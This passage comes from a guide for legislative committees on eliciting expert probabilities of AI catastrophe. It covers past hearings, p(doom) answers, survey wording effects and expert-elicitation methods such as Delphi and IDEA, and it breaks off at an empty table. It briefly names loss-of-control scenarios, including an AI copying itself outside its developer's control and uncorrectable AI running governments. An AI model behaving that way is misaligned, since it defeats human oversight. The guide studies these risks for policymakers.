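Russell told Miller he was "a little surprised" that senators had asked people with a financial interest in denying extreme risk to discuss it. There is a good case for leaving them out. They take time from witnesses without a financial interest, they often arrive with professional help, and seating them beside a university scientist makes a sales pitch look like expert opinion.

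A committee that excluded everyone with a stake would lose the people who know most about current systems. Hawley's subcommittee lost that knowledge when OpenAI stayed away. Interested parties can also make promises, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Australia, and they will lobby against a bill whether or not a committee hears them. It is better to hear their objections with an independent expert on the same panel.

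The committee should invite company staff, mainly to give facts about their own systems. It shouldn't use them or their investors to argue that the risk is small, because someone with nothing to gain can usually make that argument just as well, and more members will believe it.

### Composing a panel of eight

When a committee has no bill yet and wants to learn about catastrophic risk from AI, its staff should list the questions they need answered before they discuss specific people. They should then give each seat to the kind of person who can answer one of those questions.

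| Seat | Reason for the seat | A question to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Head of safety at a leading AI developer | Knows about tests and incidents that outsiders can't see | What result would make you stop training a model? |
| Outside evaluator of that developer's models | Can confirm or dispute the company's account | What did the company not let you test? |
| Researcher who thinks loss of control is likely | Can set out the whole argument | Which step are you least sure of? |
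| Researcher who thinks it is unlikely and has no money in AI | Gives the case for doubt without profiting from it | What would change your mind? |
| Biosecurity specialist | People could cause a catastrophe with AI that obeys them | Which step stops most people now, and does AI help with it? |
| Forecaster with a published record | Can show how often their past forecasts came true | If the risk is growing, what should we see within a year? |
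| Lawyer who studies dangerous technologies | Knows what the government can already do | Which of today's proposals would need a new law? |
| Former employee of an AI developer | Has seen how managers weigh safety against deadlines, and no longer works for them | When did managers overrule a safety concern, and who else saw it? |

The panel does not include unions, civil-liberties groups or businesses that use AI. Legislators should hear from them when there is a bill, because they can explain how it would affect them.

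Members who worry most about catastrophe should nominate the researcher who thinks it likely, and members who doubt it should nominate the researcher who thinks it unlikely. Otherwise, whoever controls the list could pick a weak advocate for the view they oppose. The chair and the ranking member can agree on the remaining six participants, with a reserve for each.

Staff should then call every candidate and ask for the best argument against their own position. Someone who can't give one will probably not be much help under questioning. Staff should also check who funds the candidates and which of them work together. Evaluators, safety researchers and former employees often belong to the same small circle, and if three of them share a donor, the committee may hear the same opinion three times. Even a well-chosen panel is not a representative sample, so an average of its members' probability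 estimates would largely reflect who was chosen.

Eight witnesses are too many for one sitting. If members have an hour for questions and talk for half of it, each witness gets less than four minutes to answer. Two sittings of four witnesses, with an hour for questions at each sitting, would double that time. The developer, evaluator, former employee and lawyer could appear at one sitting, and the two researchers, biosecurity specialist and forecaster at the other. The evaluator should speak straight after the developer, and the doubtful researcher straight after the worried one, so that they can respond to what members have just heard.

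A reserve witness should fill the same role as the witness they replace. A company that declines to appear is harder to replace, because a rival's head of safety can't speak about that company's tests. The committee can still invite the rival, publish the refusal and send written questions to the company that declined.

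## How lawmakers have asked for the probability of catastrophe

Lawmakers seldom ask experts directly how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. When they do, they rarely get a probability for a clearly defined event and date, partly because their questions rarely specify either.

### Schumer's round of 6 December 2023

Schumer opened the eighth Insight Forum by asking all 17 participants for their p(doom) and "p(hope)" for AGI. Miller reports that he gave each of them thirty seconds or less:

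17 participants × 30 seconds = 510 seconds = 8½ minutes

The round should therefore have taken at most eight and a half minutes of the hour the hosts had set aside for risks. At 150 words a minute, each participant had about 75 words to give two probabilities and the reasons for them. Anyone who first defined "doom" would have had little time left to do so.

"P(hope)" was even vaguer than p(doom). It could mean the chance that no disaster happens, which would add no information, because someone who says 20% for doom must then say 80% for hope. It could also mean the chance that AGI turns out very well. Someone could then say 20% for doom and 30% for hope, leaving 50% for everything in between, and the senators would have learned something new. Miller doesn't report anyone's p(hope), and Axios mentions only the question about doom.

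Three participants explained their answers to Miller afterwards. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had put the probability somewhere in the double digits (10% to 99%). He doubted that the exact number was worth working out. He said he found the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) and Russian roulette (about 17%) all unacceptably high.

Hodan Omaar gave a comparison instead of a number. She put the risk from AGI somewhere around that of other hypothetical and unproven risks, and thought it instructive to consider the chance that physicists create a black hole with a particle accelerator. Physicists regard that danger as negligible, so a senator who knew this would probably have inferred a tiny number, but one who had never heard of the worry about accelerators would have learned very little.

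Stuart Russell rejected the question. He told Miller that the threat of doom "is not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people are "actually deciding what's going to happen" rather than forecasting the weather.

Russell also said that a number of participants put their p(doom) at zero, and sources told Axios that some declined to answer. Nobody has published the number or names of the people in either group.

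According to Russell, the zeros coincided "almost perfectly" with the people who had a financial interest in AI. Six of the 17 participants worked for technology companies or invested in them. Probably not all six said zero, since one of them, Aleksander Mądry, led OpenAI's preparations for catastrophic risks. Russell may have meant only that nearly everyone who said zero had money at stake. Even if that was true, it wouldn't prove his further claim that people's interests "dictate their beliefs", because people who already think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it. Russell was not neutral either, having signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

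He made a better argument against the participants who put the risk at zero. He told Miller that there were many of them, but that none claimed to know how to solve the problem of controlling such systems. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects AGI soon, but it is weaker against people who doubt that AGI is coming, and the Washington Examiner reports that some panellists were sceptical that it would arrive in the near term. If Schumer had asked separately how likely AGI was, the senators could have told whether those who answered zero doubted that AGI was coming or expected it to be safe.

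Schumer's published opening statement does not contain the question, and the answers are known only because participants talked to journalists. The three named answers come from interviews, where Omaar and Russell may have explained themselves more fully than they could in thirty seconds. Schumer's staff could have kept all 17 answers by collecting them on cards.

Schumer told Axios that some participants in the forum were less worried about catastrophic risks than he had expected. Senator Todd Young, one of his co-hosts, told reporters that there were "many gradations" between doomsday and no doomsday. Young said he wanted a vocabulary and a methodology for measuring them, but asking participants for their p(doom) without defining the term provides neither.

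### Menin's question to four AI companies

On 5 October 2026, Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked four AI companies a similar question. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) lists their representatives, who testified under oath: Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Logan Graham of Anthropic, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta. Menin said that every company except Meta had agreed to come only after the Council threatened to subpoena them.

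Reporters give different versions of her question. In KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), an Associated Press report, she asked each representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". According to Dugan, who covered the hearing for The Wall Street Journal, she wanted to hear "how each of you quantify the risk". The first version calls for a figure, but a witness could answer the second by describing a method. The Council's own recording is worth checking before criticising the answers.

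Both versions are also unclear about what the witnesses should quantify. The risk in a worst-case scenario could mean its probability, the number of people it would kill, or the product of the two. Menin named no event or date, at least in the reported wording.

Dwyer's answer got the most attention. She said "I don't know" and added that it didn't matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer then repeated that OpenAI's commitment to safety mattered, not the percentage.

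Her three percentages were examples, so quoting them as OpenAI's estimate would be misleading. She also said that developers should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. That standard was more useful than a guess at the probability. Menin could have asked whether OpenAI had made that case in writing for its latest model, who had reviewed the case, and whether the Council could read it.

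The other three gave different answers, according to ABC Color's Spanish-language report *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026). Graham said that Anthropic had spent four years working on how to quantify risks, including biological and cyber risks, and that it publishes reports on how likely it thinks certain threats are. Cahill said he didn't want to be imprecise. Friend said the science was not yet rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for certain catastrophic risks.

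Menin concluded that none of the companies "can quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening". Stan (2026) summarised the exchange the same way in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. Nobody gave a number, but Graham had claimed that his company estimates some of these risks. Menin could have asked him for one figure from one of those reports. She could also have read out two of his colleagues' public estimates, Dario Amodei's 1 in 4 and Evan Hubinger's more than 10%, and asked whether he agreed with either.

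Menin got vague answers to some of her other questions too. She asked the companies to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe. That leaves the decision with OpenAI, which is what Menin was trying to change.

A week later, a committee of the UK House of Commons questioned the same four companies. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports questions about binding rules but none about probabilities. Anthropic's representative said rules should be compulsory, and OpenAI's said some should be, starting with incident reports. When a member asked Google DeepMind's Owen Larter directly whether he supported a compulsory legal framework, he said the company's priority was working on standards.

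Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, said he had wanted to expose the companies' differences, and he succeeded. Larter avoided the question, but his evasion was obvious because the question called for a yes or no. Menin's question had many possible answers, so it was harder to tell an evasion from an honest attempt. Byrne's approach can't replace a question about probability, though, because a company can support strict rules whether it thinks the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 30%.

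### Asking about someone else's number

Lawmakers can also ask experts to respond to another expert's estimate. On 29 April 2026, Bernie Sanders held a public panel at the Capitol, livestreamed for about 75 minutes, with two researchers from North America and two from China. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that the panel discussed whether prominent warnings were exaggerated, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. All four panellists said the warnings were not exaggerated.

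Experts who put the chance at 15% and experts who put it at 90% could both truthfully say that Hinton isn't exaggerating, so the panel's agreement sets a rough lower limit on their estimates but no upper limit. The agreement is also weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, because none of the four was there to argue the sceptical side. Hearing Hinton's range first may also have moved the panellists' own estimates closer to it.

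Max Tegmark gave a higher figure than Hinton, saying that the risk of civilisation collapsing as a result of unregulated AI development was "likely to be a lot higher than 20%". But civilisation could collapse without everyone dying, and Tegmark assumed that governments don't regulate AI, so the two figures don't show whether he is more pessimistic than Hinton. Sanders could have found out by asking Tegmark for the chance of human extinction alone.

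The same technique appears, on a different subject, in the Canadian Senate's session with Hinton in February 2026. According to the official transcript, Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), Senator Rodger Cuzner mentioned a forecast that AI would destroy 300 million jobs by 2030 and asked where most of them would go. Hinton first called it "crazy" to say that AI would replace only 2% of jobs, and equally crazy to say that it would replace all of them fairly quickly. On the 300 million he said, "who knows? But it will be a lot."

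He didn't give a number of his own, but he ruled out both ends of the range and explained why, so the senators learned more than Sanders's audience did. A lawmaker could ask about catastrophe in the same way, by reading an expert a very low estimate and a very high one and asking what is wrong with each.

Well-known estimates can also look better supported than they are. Senator Ted Cruz recalled in September 2026 that he had once asked Elon Musk on his podcast, "what are the odds that AI destroys humanity?" Musk said 10% to 20%, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Hinton has given the same range. Musk may have reached it independently, or he may have repeated a figure he had often heard. The answer alarmed Cruz, but he would have needed to ask how Musk arrived at it before treating it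 as a second opinion.

### Asking how much time is left

No senator asked Hinton for a probability of catastrophe at the Canadian session, even though his estimate of 10% to 20% was widely known. Senator Chantal Petitclerc instead asked "if we are even too late for precautions." Hinton said it might be too late. He then talked about mass unemployment. Some of his former students expected it within a few years, but he thought it might come more slowly. He said there might still be time to prepare for it, but not for long.

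Petitclerc had not said what the precautions were supposed to prevent, so Hinton could choose. His "maybe a year", said on the day of Sanders's September briefing, caused similar confusion. Asking experts how much time is left also reveals little about how likely they think disaster is. An engineer might tell a town to repair a bridge within a year because it will almost certainly collapse, or because there is a 2% chance that it will and the repair is cheap. An expert who gives Congress a year to act could likewise think disaster is nearly certain or fairly unlikely.

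One advantage of asking about time is that the answers help legislators plan. For example, a committee that believes it has one year won't start a 14-month inquiry.

Hinton said that nobody had any idea what would happen in ten years. He compared prediction in a fast-moving field to looking into fog, where people see clearly for a short distance and then not at all. But he also said that most experts expect AI to become more intelligent than people within 20 years.

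His warning that "we're toast" if this happens before anyone solves the problem of control is a conditional forecast. If "toast" means certain extinction, his usual estimate of 10% to 20% implies that he sees an 80% to 90% chance that people find a solution in time or that AI never overtakes them. That would be surprisingly optimistic, since he had just told the senators that nobody knows how to solve the problem. Perhaps he meant an outcome milder than extinction, or one that was less than certain. A senator could have found out by asking, "How likely is it that we find the solution in time?"

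### Probabilities in witnesses' prepared remarks and asides

Some of the clearest probabilities come from witnesses who volunteer them. In his opening statement to Josh Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo said that companies might automate all of AI research "any year now", and that he would "guess about 50% chance by end of 2028". Because he named an event and a deadline, anyone can compare his guess with what AI companies are doing on 1 January 2029, although people may disagree about whether the research is fully automated.

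However, Kokotajlo's 50% is not a probability of catastrophe. He described the danger in words, calling it "a recipe for disaster" to put AI systems in charge of building their successors. To turn his forecast into a probability of disaster, a senator would also need the chance that automated research leads to disaster. The figures below for that chance are invented.

| Chance of disaster if companies automate AI research by the end of 2028 | Chance of disaster by this route |
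|---|---|
| 10% | 50% × 10% = 5% |
| 40% | 50% × 40% = 20% |
| 80% | 50% × 80% = 40% |

The claim that Kokotajlo told the Senate there was a 50% chance of disaster by 2028 is wrong under every row of this table.

Jacob Coxon told the New York City Council that "on the current path" it was "more likely than not" that people would lose control of AI, and that this "could end in human extinction". He put the chance of losing control above 50% but gave no probability for extinction. His statement would be consistent with, for example, a 60% chance of losing control and a 2% chance of extinction.

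Coxon's forecast also assumed that the world stays "on the current path", which he was asking the Council to help change. He might give a much lower probability if governments act. The headlines of Stan's and Gioino's articles left out this condition, although they were correct that his forecast was about control and not extinction.

In an answer about China, Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, said, "With reasonably high chance, we are racing to build and grow our own adversary", meaning AI that acts against people's wishes. Ya Libnan printed the whole sentence, but Dugan's quotation in The Wall Street Journal starts after the comma, so its readers saw Turner's prediction as a statement of fact, without his qualification. A witness who wants the press to report a probability should probably put it in the middle of the sentence or give it as a number.

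Hubinger gave the estimate that most alarmed lawmakers in 2026 without a lawmaker asking for it. He posted his figure of more than 10% on X, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*. The news reached the British Parliament the same day, when Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from British safety testers. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said that it could also help with them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. In the exchange LBC quotes, he didn't say whether he believed Hubinger's estimate.

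A committee worried by a figure like this can invite the person who gave it. Hubinger specified an event and a period in his post, so members could have begun by asking for his reasons.

### What a listener can learn from each kind of answer

For each kind of answer, the table gives the compatible probabilities and a question that would narrow them down. The ranges for vague wording are rough because people use the same words differently.

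| Answer | Example | Probabilities it allows | A useful next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | Kokotajlo: about 50% for automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Close to 50% | If that happens, how likely is a disaster? |
| Zero | Several participants in December 2023 | 0%, or a small number rounded down | Is it less than one in a million? |
| A wide range | Bourgon: double digits | 10% to 99% | Is it above or below 50%? |
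| Words with a clear threshold | Coxon: "more likely than not" | Above 50% | By what year? |
| Vague words | Turner: "reasonably high chance" | Perhaps 20% to 80% | What number would you put on that? |
| A comparison | Omaar: other unproven risks | Whatever the listener thinks of those risks | How likely do you think those are? |
| A refusal | Russell: "a decision problem" | Any | What should we base the decision on? |

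Giving a single probability makes witnesses' views easier to compare, but only if they are all estimating the same event. For example, Roman Yampolskiy gave the UK committee a figure of 90%, which is hard to compare with anyone else's because it isn't clear which of several events he meant.

Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith told the Commons committee it was "possible that real harm could be caused" by people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, as LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports. Witnesses may say "possible" because they have no better estimate, but the word rules out almost nothing. Members could have asked whether he thought such harm was likely within five years.

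People who declined to give a probability had different reasons. Russell and Dwyer both thought the number was the wrong thing to ask about. Friend objected that the science could not support precise probabilities, and Ethan Mollick told the UK committee that he had no way of measuring the chance of destructive superintelligence. A lawmaker can respond to Friend's objection by asking for something less precise, such as whether the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years is above or below 1 in 100. Dwyer said that even 1% was unacceptable, so the natural follow-up is to ask whether OpenAI would accept 0.1%.

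## Writing a probability question that experts can answer

In September 2026, three AI researchers estimated the risk of human extinction, but their estimates don't show who was most worried because the time frames and conditions differ. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists all three estimates and notes that their assumptions differ.

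### The parts of an answerable question

A committee can prevent most of this confusion by settling six things before it asks.

| Part | Vague version | Version an expert can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Doom" | People die in a catastrophe |
| Threshold of harm | "A great many" | More than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period |
| Date | "Eventually" | Before 1 January 2051 |
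| Conditions | "On the current path" | Congress passes no new AI law before 2030 |
| Cause | "Because of AI" | The catastrophe would not have happened without AI |
| Form of answer | "How worried are you?" | A probability, with the lowest and highest figures you find plausible |

Events of very different severity could be called an AI catastrophe, and the threshold a question sets can change the answer more than anything else. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of people within five years, the median expert's answer for 2050 was 1% or 5%, depending on how fast AI improves.

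The second question was conditional on the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median expert's probability of the larger catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

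If the institute had left the condition out, an expert who answered 2% and another who answered 10% might have disagreed only about how fast AI will improve.

The cause is harder to pin down. Some of the institute's forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others treated most of those routes as separate risks. Suppose a terrorist group releases an engineered virus after a chatbot has helped with one laboratory step. If the question covers any catastrophe that would not have happened without AI, the deaths count provided the group needed that help, but they may not count if AI has to be the main cause. Either wording works if every expert gets the same one.

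### Five questions to replace "What is your p(doom)?"

A committee could send its experts these questions.

1. What is the probability that, before 1 January 2028, an AI developer or a government agency publicly confirms that an AI model copied itself to a computer outside its developer's control, without any person telling it to?
2. What is the probability that, in some five-year period ending before 1 January 2051, more than 10% of the people alive at its start die in a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI?
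3. What is the probability that fewer than 5,000 people are alive on 1 January 2101, and that this would not have happened without AI?
4. What is the probability that, on 1 January 2051, AI systems that nobody can shut down or correct are making the main decisions of at least one national government?
5. Suppose that next month Congress bans the release of any new AI model until a federal laboratory has tested and approved it. What would your answer to question 2 be? What would it be if Congress instead passed no new AI law before 2030?

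Question 3 covers extinction, with a small allowance for a few survivors. Question 4 covers a loss of control that people might live through.

Question 1 is included because staff can check the outcome. One outcome won't show who is right about extinction, since an expert who gives the event in Question 1 a 20% chance can be well informed whether or not it happens. But a committee that asks ten such questions every year will gradually learn which experts give sensible probabilities for the near future.

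Even a checkable question needs careful wording. The institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A committee interested in government intervention in general should instead write "restricts the release or continued use".

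The words "suppose that next month" in question 5 are meant to keep experts from treating the law's passage as evidence of danger. If a committee asks only how likely a catastrophe is "if Congress passes the law", an expert may reason that Congress will probably act only after something frightening has happened, and so give a higher probability, even though the law in this invented example halves the risk in every case.

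| | AI turns out to be dangerous (25% likely) | AI turns out to be manageable (75% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Congress passes the law | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the law | 10% | 0.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe without it | 20% | 1% |

Congress passes the law in 27.5% of possible futures (20% where AI is dangerous and 7.5% where it is manageable). The chance of catastrophe in those futures is:

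(20% × 10% + 7.5% × 0.5%) ÷ 27.5% ≈ 7.4%

In the other 72.5%, it is:

(5% × 20% + 67.5% × 1%) ÷ 72.5% ≈ 2.3%

An expert who answered honestly would therefore say 7.4% with the law and 2.3% without it, and a legislator could conclude that the law triples the risk. The committee needs the same expert's answers for the case where Congress acts next month, before anyone has learned how dangerous AI is. Those answers are about 2.9% with the law and 5.8% without it.

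### What happens when researchers change the wording

The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey randomly assigned many of them one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

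| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave somewhat higher answers, probably because naming a specific cause makes it easier to imagine. A committee that asks only about loss of control may therefore get a higher figure than one that asks about AI in general.

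Later publications can also omit part of a question's wording when they report the results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the 14.4% as an estimate of "extinction risk", although the question also covered disempowerment.

The answer format seems to matter too. Grace and colleagues also asked participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. People may give fewer very high answers when they have to leave room for four other outcomes. The researchers considered the answers to all these questions mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians.

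The effects were much larger for questions about dates. Participants asked to name the year by which such machines had a 50% chance of being possible put it about 17 years away. Those who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point about 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047 when the survey asked about automating every task and 2116 when it asked about automating every occupation.

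AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the group invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. On the general question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

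The mean answer rose by only about two percentage points, so the median's rise from 5% to 10% does not show that researchers' fear doubled. People like round numbers, so many answers sit at exactly 5% or 10%. In 2023, 47% of researchers had already answered the general question with 10% or more, and that share had to rise by only a few percentage points to move the median from 5% to 10%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the range for the middle half of the answers as 1% to 25%, which is more informative for a committee than the median.

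The largest known wording effect comes from a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute with members of the public. When the researchers asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they asked for "1 in X" odds and gave the odds of some rare events as examples, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

People may find it hard to express tiny probabilities as percentages, and may write 1% or 5% to mean "unlikely". The examples probably also lowered the answers, so 1 in 15 million isn't necessarily closer to what people believe. Experts who work with small probabilities should be less easily swayed, but a committee shouldn't count on that. The committee can leave out the examples and print a plain scale beside each question (10% is 1 in 10, 0.1% is 1 in 1,000, 0.001% is 1 in 100,000).

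### Anchoring and answering aloud

People's estimates tend to move towards any number they have just heard, an effect known as anchoring. In an experiment from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. They had rigged the wheel to stop at either 10 or 65. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, even though everyone could see that the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

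Experts on AI risk have heard many estimates that could anchor their own. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% at around the same time, but Hinton had been giving estimates of 10% to 20% for years, so Hinton's answer doesn't show that he was anchored. It does show why a committee shouldn't put a number in its question, because Hinton might also have said no if asked whether 2% was unreasonable.

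Answering in turn in front of others makes anchoring worse and adds social pressure. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. His participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, even though the right one was obvious. They conformed much less often when they could write their answers privately. The right answer to a question about extinction isn't obvious, so an expert has even more reason to wonder whether the others know something they don't.

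Employers add to the pressure. When Chuck Schumer asked each participant in turn in December 2023, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer in front of competitors and senators. An employee who privately puts the risk at 20% may say "low but not zero" to avoid a headline about the company. Someone who works for a campaign group may find it just as awkward to say 1%.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get a group's judgement without these pressures. The experts never meet, and each privately answers a questionnaire and explains their answers. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and each expert can revise their own answers. Most studies stop after two or three rounds.

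A Delphi study usually takes weeks or months, although each round may take an expert less than an hour. In a 1999 review by the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in two. They also usually beat groups that met and talked without a set procedure. However, many of the studies asked students general-knowledge questions, which are very different from forecasting questions about AI.

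The largest recent example for AI risk is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. After the first round, experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymized reasons for them. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

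The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, and rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments continue as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

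| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks reached 10%. With them, five still exceeded 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

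These figures are much higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.08% to 1% for 2030, partly because the thresholds for catastrophe differ. The institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 800 million people, while the Delphi study's definition includes a wave of cybercrime that costs $101 billion and kills nobody. A legislator who quotes the 21% should also quote the study's definition.

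The scale also had a gap. After testing it on six experts, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The level below still ended at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. Staff who change one threshold should check the levels on either side of it.

They kept their description of pragmatic measures short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people. The drawback is that one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a treaty. A committee considering a particular bill can avoid this problem by describing the bill.

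About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, leaving fewer than 60 people from the rest of the world. That is a weakness on a subject like competition between states, which Chinese experts may see very differently. The recruits may also have been unusually worried, since people who study AI risks, or volunteer for a survey about them, often are. Running more survey rounds with the same panel can't correct for its makeup.

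### The IDEA protocol

Experts in a Delphi study can't question each other directly. Mark Burgman and colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which adds a discussion.

Each expert first investigates the question alone and privately gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best estimate, in that order. Thinking about both ends first makes it harder to settle on one number and then defend it. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names, and the experts discuss why they differ, looking for different readings of the question and for evidence that some of them hadn't seen. They don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these, usually by averaging.

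The process can fit into a one-day workshop or take a few weeks by email and video call. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested it in a study published in 2018, in which 76 participants in eight groups estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion improved the estimates further, partly by clarifying ambiguous words.

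A discussion can also let a senior or talkative person sway the others. The private second estimate reduces this risk but does not remove it, so the facilitator needs to call on quiet people and ask for arguments against the view most of the group seems to hold.

### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can accurately judge how much they know. Analysts have used it to study nuclear accidents and volcanoes, among other subjects.

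The analyst first writes ten or more test questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't. For each question, each expert gives a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. The experts then answer the real questions in the same way. The analyst scores each expert on the test questions and uses the scores to weight their answers to the real ones.

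Suppose three experts each answer ten test questions with ranges. The first expert's ranges contain nine of the ten correct answers, as they should. The second expert's ranges are narrow and contain only four, so this expert is badly overconfident and gets little or no weight. The third expert's ranges also contain nine, but they are so wide that they are nearly useless, so this expert gets less weight than the first.

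Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies in 2017. They set the weights using most of each study's test questions and checked them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than one with equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. That result would be very unlikely by luck, though Cooke was helping to test his own method. The method takes more work than the other two, often several months, because good test questions are hard to find.

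For AI, an analyst might ask how a new model scored on a test whose results are not yet public, or how many security incidents a company will report next quarter. An expert who predicts these well has shown good calibration on short-term technical questions, but may still be poor at judging whether governments would cooperate to shut down a dangerous system in 2045. Cooke's method can't test that judgment, and nobody has shown that skill at short-term questions carries over to it. Weighting experts also creates a political problem, since a chair would have to tell some members that the expert they nominated will get almost no weight.

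Studies can show that Delphi and IDEA improve answers that can be checked later, but not that they improve estimates of extinction. Both methods can still clear up misunderstandings and show the reasons behind the estimates. If a panel's estimates move closer together, its members may have learned something or may have just given in, and the organisers need written reasons to tell which.

When a forecast has no clear result to check it against, some researchers ask experts to predict what a panel of experts will say in the future. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for its scenarios of AI progress, but its report at first presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, in the corrected version the average expert expects 23% of panellists in 2030 to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. A committee would probably also mistake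 this for a 23% chance of rapid progress.

### A two-hour session with eight experts

A committee that has eight experts for two hours can use a shortened version of IDEA. The experts do the private work at home, so the committee can spend the meeting discussing their reasons.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
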